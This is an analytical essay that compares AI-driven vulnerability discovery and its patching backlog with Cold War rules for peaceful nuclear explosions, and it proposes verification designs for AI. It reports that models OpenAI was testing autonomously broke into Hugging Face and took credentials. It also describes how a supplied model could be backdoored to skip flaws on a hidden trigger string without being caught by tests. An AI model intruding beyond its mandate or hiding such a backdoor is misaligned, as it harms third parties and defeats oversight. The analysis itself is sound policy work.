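By May 22, 2026, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 flaws of that severity, and the maintainers had patched 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

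Organizations that scanned their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported in March that an earlier Claude model had found 22 in two weeks. Business customers using Claude Security with a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic's partners had together found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, but the company did not say how many they had fixed in total.

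So Mozilla alone fixed more flaws than the maintainers of all those open-source projects had fixed at the high and critical levels. The counts are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic does not break down Mozilla's 271 flaws by severity. But the gap is large, and a plausible cause is the number of people available to fix flaws. Research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard found that in 94 percent of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90 percent of the code added in a year (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

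OpenAI has tried to supply some of the missing labor through *Patch the Planet* (2026), in which engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits checked every finding by hand and wrote patches with the maintainers. By June, they had found hundreds of issues across 19 projects, and the projects had accepted dozens of patches into their code. OpenAI kept the human review because its models still raised many false alarms.

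In November the company described a much larger automated effort. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that one run of its system validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, each of which would let an ordinary user take greater control of a machine. The run also generated patches for them, and cost $1.2 million. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that the system built a working exploit for every flaw, at about $1,280 each. Maintainers still have to check and accept each generated patch, so fewer than 948 flaws may have been removed from Linux. Attackers with an equally capable model would pay about the same for an exploit.

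Linux maintainers were already under strain. TechSpot (2026) reports that each new release of the kernel used to fix about 500 recorded vulnerabilities and that a recent one fixed more than 1,500. Maintainers received five to ten security reports a day in 2026, up from two or three a week two years earlier. Most of the recorded flaws are minor or affect obsolete parts of the system, but someone still has to read each report to find the serious ones.

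### Doubts about the figures

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discovery of so many flaws, but the small number of patches made him suspicious. He wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, but gave no comparison to support this. Anthropic says that many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, and claims an advantage for Mythos Preview mainly with the most sophisticated flaws and with exploits.

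VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, made a more detailed challenge in September. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's public totals with its ledger of individual findings. Anthropic had by then counted 26,153 findings. Its dashboard listed 421 as patched by maintainers, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed.

Garrity also compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Outside experts in the May review also lowered many of the model's ratings. The headline count of high and critical flaws is therefore probably too high, perhaps by a third or more, though the corrected count would still be large. Garrity's complaint is about the accounts, and he considers such models very useful for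 finding flaws.

Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches in May. Many reports were recent, and maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the company's count might be too low. Maintainers also had more reports than they could handle.

Later figures show that the first explanation, recent reporting, can no longer account for most of the gap. According to its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities by November 2, and maintainers had patched 629 of them, or 12 percent. In May, they had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6 percent. The 90 days for the flaws reported by May ran out in August. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, about 60 percent of them would still have been unpatched in November. Some reports were false alarms or duplicates and needed no patch, but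 overload seems the most likely cause of the gap.

The ledger partly addresses Schneier's complaint about secrecy. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. When it later releases the description, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the company has not changed the text. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether the finding is serious or even real. The Soviet program left a similar gap because the ministry published general outcomes but few technical results, and its benefits remain hard to judge decades later. Software users, by contrast, will eventually see most of the evidence if Anthropic keeps to its disclosure policy.

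### A growing backlog

The dashboard figures allow a rough calculation of how far repair has fallen behind discovery. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May totals in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic's own page gives the November totals, from 164 days (23.4 weeks) later.

- New reports: 5,087 − 1,596 = 3,491, or about 149 a week.
- New patches: 629 − 97 = 532, or about 23 a week.
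- Backlog of reported but unpatched flaws: 1,499 in May and 4,458 in November, an increase of about 126 a week.

With a starting backlog of B₀, r reports a week and p patches a week, the backlog after t weeks is B₀ + (r − p)t, which shrinks only when p is larger than r. To stop the backlog growing at the present rate of reporting, maintainers would have to patch about six and a half times as fast. If Anthropic stopped reporting, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog at their present speed.

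The danger depends on what share of these flaws attackers find for themselves. If that share is s, attackers know about s times the backlog. No reliable figure for s seems to exist. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that people were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws in OpenAI's Linux run. This suggests that others may often find the same flaws, but it covers only one heavily studied program and does not show what attackers knew.

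The table therefore uses three assumed values of s. It counts every unpatched report as a real flaw, which overstates the danger, and the last column holds both weekly rates constant for another 26 weeks.

| Assumed share found by attackers | May 2026 | November 2026 | May 2027, if rates hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 15 | 45 | 77 |
| 10 percent | 150 | 446 | 774 |
| One third | 500 | 1,486 | 2,581 |

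Attackers could use these flaws, but Anthropic did not create them. Without the search, they would have stayed in the software with nobody working on a repair. Assuming 10 percent of the patched flaws were usable, the 629 patches have taken about 63 usable flaws away from attackers. That benefit is real but small compared with the 446 that remain.

The search can also add to the danger. If someone stole the list of unpatched flaws, s would rise toward 100 percent for every flaw on it, including the many that Anthropic and its reviewers have confirmed but lack the capacity to report.

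The spread of similar models should also raise s over time. TechSpot reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, recently helped find more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects. Two capable models that read the same code will probably find many of the same flaws. So a defender who finds a flaw first gains little if nobody fixes it before an attacker finds it.

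Attackers also seem to act faster than they used to. *LLMs and the kernel security process*, a set of talk slides by the senior Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, gives the mean time to exploit as 63 days in 2018, 32 in 2020, 5 in 2024 and minus 7 in 2026. The negative figure presumably means that the average attack began a week before the flaw became public or a patch appeared. Such averages normally cover only the small minority of flaws that somebody exploited, and a few long-running secret attacks can pull them down. Even so, the old assumption that defenders had weeks to install a patch no longer looks safe.

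### An intrusion by models under test

Unlike the backlog, which is a risk of future harm, the July intrusion at Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was testing has already harmed another company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from beginning to end. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the digital keys that services use to identify themselves. The company found no sign that the agents had altered its public models and datasets, but it was still checking whether they had reached customer or partner data.

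When Hugging Face published this, it did not know who was responsible and had already reported the intrusion to the police. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believes there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

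The incident resembles the Gnome leak. In both cases, an organization was running an experiment it considered legitimate, containment failed, and the effects spread beyond the experiment. The visible damage at Hugging Face was modest. But a model that can break into a company by accident could do much more damage if someone used it maliciously, and any developer that tests such models exposes others to a similar risk.

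One benefit of defensive AI was that Hugging Face detected and analyzed the intrusion largely with its own AI. It then published a 23-page report. OpenAI's account at that stage was seven bullet points, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Outsiders therefore learned most of what they knew about the accident from Hugging Face, which had suffered it.

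## Rules about which device or model may be used

One way to permit a dangerous tool is to control which version people may use. American officials looked for such a rule in the autumn of 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in Geneva on ending nuclear weapon tests. The Americans wanted Plowshare to continue under a ban, so they needed a way to set off explosives at a canal site without teaching weapon designers anything new.

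### Four ideas from the weapons laboratories

Nordyke lists four ideas that the American weapons laboratories had at the time:

- No measuring instruments: a country could use any device it liked, with foreign observers present, but could not measure how the device performed.
- A frozen stockpile: each country would place some devices in an international store on the day the ban took effect, and use only those.
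- Exchanged devices: the United States and Britain would use Soviet devices, and the Soviet Union would use theirs.
- Opened devices: a country could use its own devices if the other nuclear powers in the treaty could inspect them.

The ban on instruments would have suited Plowshare's engineers best, because they could have used the newest explosives. But designers could often learn enough from the yield alone, so the ban gave the other side no reason to feel safe.

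The frozen stockpile dealt with this problem. If every device was older than the ban, firing one would teach its designers little. But civil engineers would have had to keep using the explosives of 1958, and a canal dug with those would have released far more radioactivity than one dug with the low-fission explosives developed later.

An exchange would have stopped a country from testing its own designs on its own projects. The supplier could still have learned from the result, so in principle it could have tested a new design on the other side's canal. It would more likely have sent an old one, for fear that the recipient would take it apart. Opening devices to inspection would have let the other side learn whatever the owner learned, so a country would presumably have opened only designs it no longer needed to protect. Nordyke reports that people at the time expected all three ideas (exchange,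 inspection and a stockpile) to leave Plowshare with obsolete explosives. The Atomic Energy Commission recommended the stockpile in November 1958.

### Bargaining over blueprints

In December the American delegation proposed that an international control commission supervise the devices and observe peaceful explosions. The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, objected that a treaty to end tests should allow no nuclear explosions "for any purpose whatsoever". Within ten days the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, softened this position, telling the Supreme Soviet that peaceful explosions might be possible if East and West carried out equal numbers and each side could examine the other's devices inside and out.

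Edward Teller, a leading American weapon physicist, had already told a Senate subcommittee in March 1958 that effective inspection would mean opening up the explosive. He warned that this "certainly would give away a lot of information" that the government guarded closely. Teller meant this as an argument against a test ban, and Nordyke suspects that Soviet officials may have taken up the idea for the same reason.

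On January 30, 1959, the American ambassador, James Wadsworth, presented a draft article that combined the stockpile with open inspection. A country would give four months' notice of an explosion and state its purpose, date, location, expected yield and planned measurements. It would also describe how it would prevent substantial fallout outside the immediate area. It could then choose between two kinds of device:

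- An old device, which the country had placed in a guarded depository before the ban began. The owner could check its safety and reliability while the other parties watched.
- A new device, if the other parties could inspect it inside and out and study detailed drawings.

Wadsworth argued that neither an old device nor a new one would give its owner a military advantage. The owner would learn nothing new from an old device, and the other parties would also know the design of a new one. He expected some new civil devices to be too heavy or bulky for military use, so their owners could safely reveal them. This was optimistic, because the low-fission explosives that Plowshare most wanted depended on advanced thermonuclear design.

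Tsarapkin replied on February 23. He accused the United States of trying to legalize nuclear tests, but then set out the Soviet Union's terms for allowing peaceful explosions. It wanted a full description and blueprints of each device in advance, inspection of the device inside and out, and equal numbers of explosions for the two sides. Nordyke points out that requiring equal numbers would have given the Soviet Union a veto, since it could have blocked every Western project by carrying out none of its own. This was a real possibility, because the Soviet Union had no civil program until 1965.

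The United States nevertheless accepted the Soviet proposal for the time being, and announced at the United Nations later in 1959 that the two sides had agreed in principle, although they had not agreed on which devices to open for inspection. The disagreement became acute in 1960 over explosions for seismic research, which raised the same question. The United States first offered to show only the outside of each device, and the Soviet Union demanded to see the inside.

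On July 12, 1960, the United States proposed that all three powers contribute outmoded weapons to a pool and be allowed to inspect the insides of every weapon in it. Jacobson and Stein note in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966) that the United States was offering its main adversary secrets it withheld from most of its allies.

American officials were willing to open old weapons but worried about the precedent. The *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* from June 1960, published in the State Department's historical series Foreign Relations of the United States, records Defense Secretary Thomas Gates saying that Plowshare would use very sophisticated weapons and that having to open them would cause difficulties. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, gave the example of the "Ditch-digger", a planned device for canals based on theory so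 advanced that the United States might not be able to show its interior even to Britain. Tsarapkin was also demanding blueprints and samples of the materials in each device, which McCone called ridiculous.

In a presentation enclosed with the *Letter From Herter to McCone*, President Eisenhower's science advisers recommended letting Soviet inspectors examine obsolete devices whose design the Soviet Union already knew. These devices would be enough for seismic research and some exploratory civil work. But the advisers thought that commercially useful civil explosions would need the most advanced thermonuclear designs, which the United States could not show to the inspectors in the foreseeable future. Allowing such explosions without restriction would create "an almost unlimited means of evading" the ban. The advisers reluctantly concluded that an effective ban would restrict the civil program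 unless the United States ran it openly.

Tsarapkin called the pool a step forward, but said the Soviet Union planned no nuclear explosions for research and so would contribute no devices. Eisenhower had expected this. In *Telegram 219 to London* (1960), he told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that he would next offer to open American devices without asking for anything in return. McCone believed Soviet officials already knew of this second offer when they rejected the first, according to a *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. If he was right, they had little reason to accept a pool that would have required them to reveal their own secrets.

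Eisenhower never made the second offer because it required authorization from Congress, which was unwilling to give it in an election year. The *Memorandum of Discussion at the 455th Meeting of the National Security Council* records McCone's view that opening these particular devices would reveal nothing but might set a precedent for Plowshare. Eisenhower said that Congress loved to keep "secrets which the enemy has had for so long".

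The Kennedy administration went further on March 21, 1961, when it accepted the Soviet demand for full disclosure and inspection, for peaceful explosions as well as research ones. Jacobson and Stein report that Soviet scientists could have examined American research devices even if the Soviet Union showed none of its own. Resistance inside the government seems to have eased by then. Gullion's *Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the U.S. Disarmament Administration* lists three objections by the Atomic Energy Commission to the delegation's instructions that month, and none concerns opening devices to inspection.

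The concession came too late. On the same day, Tsarapkin demanded that a council representing three groups of states replace the control system's single administrator, and complained about French nuclear tests. Jacobson and Stein conclude that Soviet preparations for a new series of weapon tests must already have been under way. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September, and the conference ended in January 1962 without a treaty. The talks therefore show that open inspection was hard to agree on, but not whether it would have worked.

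### A joint device

By 1977 the United States was ending Plowshare, and the Soviet Union was now the one with a large civil program to protect in new talks on a complete test ban. That autumn, the head of the Soviet delegation, Igor Morokhov, and his deputy, Roland Timerbaev, informally asked several American delegates to consider three arrangements. Two were the exchange of devices and full access to each other's designs, much as in 1958. The third was joint development and manufacture of civil explosives.

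A joint device would have prevented either side from gaining a private lead, because both would have known everything about it. But designers from rival weapons laboratories would have had to work together and would inevitably have learned from each other. Nordyke says the idea would have been unthinkable in the 1950s. In 1977, the American delegation gave little attention to any of the three offers. It had refused to consider any separate arrangement for civil explosions, and with Plowshare ending it had little to gain from one. Within two weeks the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, accepted a moratorium on civil explosions, so the negotiators no longer needed a rule about devices.

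### Two power grids

The table gives a rough AI counterpart for each of these designs. These counterparts are inferences from the nuclear record, although some are close to published proposals. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves.

| Nuclear design | AI counterpart | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| No measuring instruments | Any model, but no training on the results and no stored exploits | Models that get better at attack through defensive work |
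| Frozen stockpile | Only models that existed on an agreed date | New and more dangerous models |
| Exchanged devices | A model supplied by the other side | Use of a home-built model that could also attack |
| Opened devices | Disclosed weights and training records | Hidden abilities |
| Joint development | A model that both sides build | A private lead for either side |

Suppose two rival states, Northland and Southland, each want to secure their power grids by having a model search their substation relays for flaws. These relays are small computers that cut the current when a line is overloaded, and both states buy many of them from the same manufacturers. A flaw that Northland finds in its own relays probably exists in Southland's too, so each government fears that the other's defensive work will produce a way to black out its cities.

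#### Use without learning

Under the first rule in the table, Northland could run any model, but it would have to delete each exploit once it had patched the flaw, and it could not train later models on what it found. AI companies often make a similar promise not to train on their business customers' data.

The rule suits software worse than it suited explosions. Canal engineers wanted a hole in the ground and did not need measurements of the device. Northland's engineers cannot repair a relay without knowing what is wrong with it, so they need the same finding that worries Southland. Southland also could not check that Northland had deleted anything, since a copy of an exploit fits on a memory stick. A customer can sue a company that breaks its promise, but Southland would have no comparable remedy.

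#### Frozen models

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the closest published proposal to a frozen stockpile. This draft treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Existing models would stay in use, and inspectors would monitor AI chips to check whether they were running those models or training new ones. The drafters want to prevent AI far more capable than people, rather than attacks on power grids, and they admit that the treaty would give up some beneficial capabilities.

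If Northland and Southland agreed on a freeze, each could deposit a copy of its permitted model and use only that one. Checking for alterations would be easier than in 1959, because inspectors could compare hashes of the model's file without seeing what was inside. But unlike a stockpiled explosive, which could be used only once, a model can search for flaws indefinitely, and its owner can copy it. Southland would also have to make sure that Northland was not secretly using a better model elsewhere.

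The main weakness of a freeze is that attackers keep improving, and criminals or other governments may have newer models than the frozen one. Peaceful nuclear explosions did not have this problem, because an explosive from 1958 would have broken the same rock just as well twenty years later. Suppose attackers can find A flaws in Northland's relays when the freeze begins, and this number grows by a fraction g each year. If the frozen model can find only F of the flaws, and engineers patch all F, then after t years attackers can use A(1 + g)ᵗ − F flaws.

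With assumed values of A = 100, F = 90 and g = 0.3, attackers have 10 usable flaws at the start, 40 after one year, 79 after two and 130 after three. Real growth could be much slower or faster. Northland's engineers might also learn to use the frozen model better, but the protection shrinks whenever attackers improve faster than the engineers do.

A freeze would stay useful much longer if it also bound the attackers, which is one reason the draft treaty is meant to cover every country. Its drafters estimate that a freeze by the United States and China alone would work for perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up. Northland and Southland could expect about the same if only they froze their models.

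Retraining could keep the models current, but it raises a problem similar to one that arose with old bombs. In June 1960, according to the *Memorandum for the Files by McCone*, a congressional committee discussed using old gun-type devices for seismic research, including whether the devices would need modifications and whether those would count as weapon development. Retraining a model to find flaws in a new relay could also make it better at attacking that relay. The freeze therefore limits what the model can do only if the treaty forbids retraining, in which case the model goes out of date.

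#### A model from the rival

Southland could agree to use only a model that Northland supplies. Northland would then be familiar with the tool, and Southland would not need to develop its own. Software users already depend on foreign models to some extent. For example, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 has helped find flaws in open-source code used worldwide.

In that case, maintainers can check each reported flaw, but Southland's problem would be the flaws that Northland's model did not report. If an explosive had been sabotaged, it would probably have failed to dig the canal, and everyone would have seen it. Sabotage is harder to notice in a model, because it can report that a flawed relay is safe, and that report would look the same as one from an unsabotaged model that found no flaw.

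Southland could expose clumsy sabotage by planting known flaws in test code and seeing whether the model caught them. But Northland might have trained the model to ignore flaws only in code that contained a particular string of eight letters and digits. With 36 possible characters in each position, there are 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, such strings. If Southland tested a million at random, its chance of hitting the right one would be about one in 2.8 million. Southland might find the sabotage another way, such as by studying the model's weights, but could not count on it.

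Where the model runs is also a problem. If it runs on Northland's computers, Northland sees the code of Southland's grid. If it runs on Southland's, Southland has a copy it can use against Northland. Southland could check the supplied model's work with a model of its own, but then Northland would again face the home-built model that the exchange was meant to avoid. For two hostile states, this is probably the worst of the five designs.

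#### Opened models

Letting another country inspect a model's weights would give away more than showing it the blueprints of a nuclear device, though inspectors might learn less. A country that received the blueprints still needed materials and factories to build the device, while a country that receives the weights has the model itself and needs only enough chips to run it. Yet Southland's experts would learn little directly from the weights, because nobody can yet reliably determine a model's abilities by reading them. Nuclear experts, by contrast, could probably have judged from a drawing whether a design was new.

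Training records would be more informative, since they could show whether developers had deliberately taught a model to write exploits. But the skill can also come from general coding ability, as with Mythos Preview, so a dangerous model's records might show no such training. Southland would learn more by testing what Northland's model could do, on a computer that neither side could copy the model from.

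Inspectors might also confirm that a developer had followed a rule without seeing the developer's secrets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) considers rules on large-scale training, such as a requirement to stop if a model's offensive cyber capabilities reach a certain level. Companies and governments that use AI chips may fear that inspections will expose their data and software to spies and saboteurs. Baker argues that secure, privacy-preserving methods could reduce this fear to a level that states accepted in nuclear arms control. Nearly all countries disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union also shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

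These methods needed more research when Baker wrote. If they work, Southland could confirm, without receiving the model, that Northland had kept to an agreed limit on training. The negotiators of 1960 had no such option and had to choose between showing a device's interior and asking for trust. However, Southland could use such an inspection only to check how Northland had trained the model, not whether Northland was using it to plan an attack.

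#### A jointly built model

The draft treaty on artificial superintelligence cites Brundage (2024) and Hausenloy and colleagues (2023) for the idea of a joint global AI project, intended to avoid a race rather than to protect power grids. Its drafters prefer to halt development, because they think nobody, including an international body, yet knows how to align advanced AI with human values.

A joint model for the two grids would ease some of the problems with the other designs. Engineers from both countries would see the training data and could watch for sabotage, and they could keep improving the model as attackers improved. Both grids would be better protected against criminals and other states. But Northland and Southland would each know how to attack with the model and which flaws it tended to miss, so each could still attack the other, though neither would have a lead.

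The two governments could reduce this danger by keeping the model on jointly guarded computers and using it only on the relays that both countries buy. They would report each flaw the model finds to the manufacturer, and both would install the patch at about the same time. Neither would have to show the other its control-room software, but the arrangement would not protect that software. Until engineers had updated the relays, both governments would know of flaws in each other's grids, and old substation equipment can take years to replace.

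## Common limits and on-site inspection

None of these rules about devices ever entered a treaty. In the 1970s American and Soviet negotiators tried a simpler approach and limited the yield of every underground explosion, whatever its device or purpose. If canal explosions and weapon tests face the same limit, a government cannot run a larger weapon test by claiming to dig a canal. Inspectors can then measure the size of the explosion and worry less about the designers' intentions.

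### The gap in the 1974 treaty

By the time the two governments negotiated the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, Plowshare was fading and the Soviet program was growing. Nordyke reports that the United States insisted on the same limit for civil explosions and weapon tests. Igor Morokhov, who later made the informal offers of 1977, wanted civil explosions away from the test sites to be exempt from the weapon limit. Failing that, he wanted a limit of 400 to 600 kt, high enough for digging the canal toward the Caspian Sea.

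The United States and the Soviet Union limited weapon tests to 150 kt in the 1974 treaty and postponed the question of civil explosions. The treaty counted every explosion at a declared test site as a weapon test, while Article III exempted explosions anywhere else. Without a second treaty, a government could have detonated a 500 kt warhead in a remote area and called the explosion an excavation experiment, and nobody could easily have proved otherwise.

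According to the 1976 White House paper at the Ford Library Museum, the United States wanted that second treaty to ensure that civil explosions gave no weapons benefit that the 1974 treaty ruled out, and to let each side check this. The talks opened in Moscow in October 1974 and took six rounds over 18 months.

The United States got its common limit of 150 kt. The Soviet Union got permission for groups of explosions totaling up to 1,500 kt, which would have suited a row of canal explosives. It also got a written promise to consider larger single explosions later, but the limit stayed at 150 kt.

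The treaty still requires every explosion outside the test sites to have a peaceful application. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's guide *PNE Treaty* adds that an agreed statement rules out instruments and procedures that serve only weapon testing. But a mistake about purpose now mattered much less, because a designer who secretly tested a 50 kt warhead in a gas project would have learned nothing he couldn't have learned from a legal weapon test. The common limit removed most of the reason to cheat, though not the ability. This worked only while weapon tests of the same size were legal. Under a complete ban, the common limit would be zero, and civil explosions would have to stop too.

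### What each side had to reveal

Under the treaty's protocol, which a National Academies book reprints in an appendix, the duties grew with the planned total yield. The duties in each row of the table are in addition to those in the rows above it.

| Planned total yield | Duties of the country carrying out the explosion |
|---|---|
| Any | Report the purpose, place, date, yield and rock type in advance, and the actual time and yield within 90 days afterward |
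| Above 50 kt | Report the number of explosives and the yield, position, depth and timing of each |
| Above 75 kt | Describe the geology of the site in detail |
| Above 100 kt | Supply a map and a list of facilities, and admit observers if both governments think it appropriate |
| Above 150 kt (groups only) | Admit observers and let them measure each yield |
| Above 500 kt | Let observers set up a local network of seismic stations |

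The first notice was due at least 90 days before workers began to lower the explosives, or 180 days if their total yield was above 100 kt. In an emergency, a country could give as little as 30 days' notice for an explosion of up to 100 kt. That clause would have covered a runaway gas well like the one at Urtabulak.

Group explosions needed observers because seismographs in another country register only the total yield. Accepting observers was a large concession by the Soviet Union, which had never before allowed on-site observation on its territory under an arms control agreement.

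The observers could examine rock samples, watch workers lower each explosive and fill the hole, and keep the entrance in view until everyone left for the detonation. They could ask for photographs, which the host's staff took with an instant camera, making one copy for each side. They could not see inside the canister that held the explosive, read design documents or approach the firing equipment. The Soviet Union no longer demanded, as it had in 1959, to inspect devices inside and out, because a limit on yield did not require such inspections.

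The observers' equipment might have contained hidden sensors, so they had to deliver two identical sets in sealed containers. The host chose which set they would use and could keep the other until 30 days after the explosion, presumably to take it apart. Each set had two recorders that ran at the same time. Both sides received copies of the data, and an agreed random process decided which recorder the observers took home.

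### A group of eight

Suppose the Soviet Union had planned to dig a stretch of canal with eight explosives of 100 kt each, in separate holes 250 meters apart. The total is 800 kt. Each explosion is under 150 kt and the total is under 1,500 kt, so the group is legal, but it triggers every duty in the table. The protocol's formulas give the details:

- Depth: at least 30 × 100^(1/3.4), or about 116 meters.
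- Observers: up to the number of explosives plus ten, so 18.
- Seismic stations: up to the number of explosives plus five, so 13.
- Timing: no more than (250 − 10 × ∛100) ÷ 6, or about 34 milliseconds, between one explosion and the next.

The timing rule presumably kept the shock from one hole from wrecking the instruments in the next before they had done their work.

Now suppose the plan was a lie, and engineers had put a 450 kt warhead in one hole and 50 kt explosives in the other seven. The total is still 800 kt, so a seismograph in Norway could show much the same reading. To catch this, the observers needed to measure the yield in each hole.

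They would get it from an electrical cable in the same hole as the explosive, ending about 14 meters from the bottom of the canister. The shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it, starting at the end nearest the explosion. As the cable shortens, its electrical frequency changes, so instruments at the surface can follow the shock front up the hole. The White House paper names one such instrument, the SLIFER.

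A shock front slows as it spreads. In a given rock, the distance it travels before slowing to a particular speed grows roughly with the cube root of the yield. If the front from a 1 kt explosion slows to that speed after 4 meters, one that slows to it after 18.6 meters came from an explosion of (18.6 ÷ 4)³, or about 100 kt. The front from the 450 kt warhead would not slow to it until about 31 meters. The calculation depends on the rock's density and water content, which is why the observers had a right to rock samples.

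### Stricter rules that nobody used

In 1987 the two governments agreed to tighten the protocol, and in June 1990 they signed a new one. It gave each side the right to inspect any civil explosion above 35 kt. Above 50 kt, each side could also measure the yield with a buried cable and set up a local seismic network. The old protocol had guaranteed access only above 150 kt, and no single explosion could legally be that large.

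No inspector ever attended a civil explosion under either version. By the time the treaty was signed in May 1976, Plowshare was effectively over and Soviet interest in the canal had declined. Nordyke reports that no later civil explosion was large enough for the original on-site rules to apply. Civil explosions had ended by the time the new protocol took effect.

The lower thresholds would have mattered at Azgir, where the largest of the seven unexplained Soviet explosions had a yield of 103 kt. Under the 1990 rules, American inspectors could have examined the site and measured the yield, though they might still have been unsure of the explosion's purpose. But most Soviet civil explosions were below both thresholds, so even the 1990 rules would have required only paperwork for them. Nobody knows how well the scheme would have worked against a government that tried to cheat.

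### What could play the part of yield

Yield suited a treaty because each government feared larger warheads, among other things, and because instruments could measure it. A limit of 150 kt also meant the same amount of energy in 1990 as in 1976. No single number for AI has all three properties. The table compares three candidates, and its judgments are mostly inferences.

| Possible limit | What an outsider can observe | Main weakness |
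|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large data centers, their power and cooling; the amount used in a training run only from records or special chips | Better methods produce more ability from the same compute |
| Measured cyber ability | Test scores, for models that the developer lets outsiders test | The strongest models may be internal, and tests can understate ability |
| Scale of deployment | Rough total capacity; the actual use only from records | A small deployment can do serious harm |

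#### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Like yield, it is a single number that does not depend on purpose. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for frontier models, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

That threshold now looks too high. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ in a single run, even with no restraint on its research. He attributes this to better algorithms, but still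 calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, went further the same day, saying that reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. It expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors', so the proposal is not obviously self-serving.

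The disclosure may be less damaging than it sounds. In an online discussion the next day, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rest on compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" doesn't rule out the strongest Claude models having used more, and that the important number is how much compute the dangerous abilities require. Nesov guesses that techniques new in 2026 make the same compute about three times as effective.

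If developers made that threefold gain every year, an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ after t years, or about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. A limit meant to restrain the same ability would have to fall tenfold roughly every two years. The 150 kt limit needed no such revision, because the energy required to break rock did not fall.

Each reduction would also bring more companies and data centers under inspection. When negotiators lowered the threshold for civil explosions to 35 kt, only a few more remote sites became open to inspection. A limit of 10²⁴ operations, as in the draft treaty on artificial superintelligence, would presumably subject much ordinary business to it.

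Daley still defends monitoring training compute in the near term, because a large training run gives visible signs before the model is finished. But a developer might split a run among several companies. A finished model can also gain abilities without another training run, by using more compute on each answer.

#### Measured ability

A limit could instead apply to the results of training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means better predictions. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

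Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, values loss as a research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, because it does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability, while o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. A developer can also make its loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers do not pay for a better loss.

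Testing the finished model avoids this problem. For cyber defense, the obvious limit would be a maximum score on a benchmark such as ExploitGym, which measures something close to what governments fear. But inspectors would need access to unreleased models. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's index, while its strongest released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. An outsider who tested only released models would have missed the difference.

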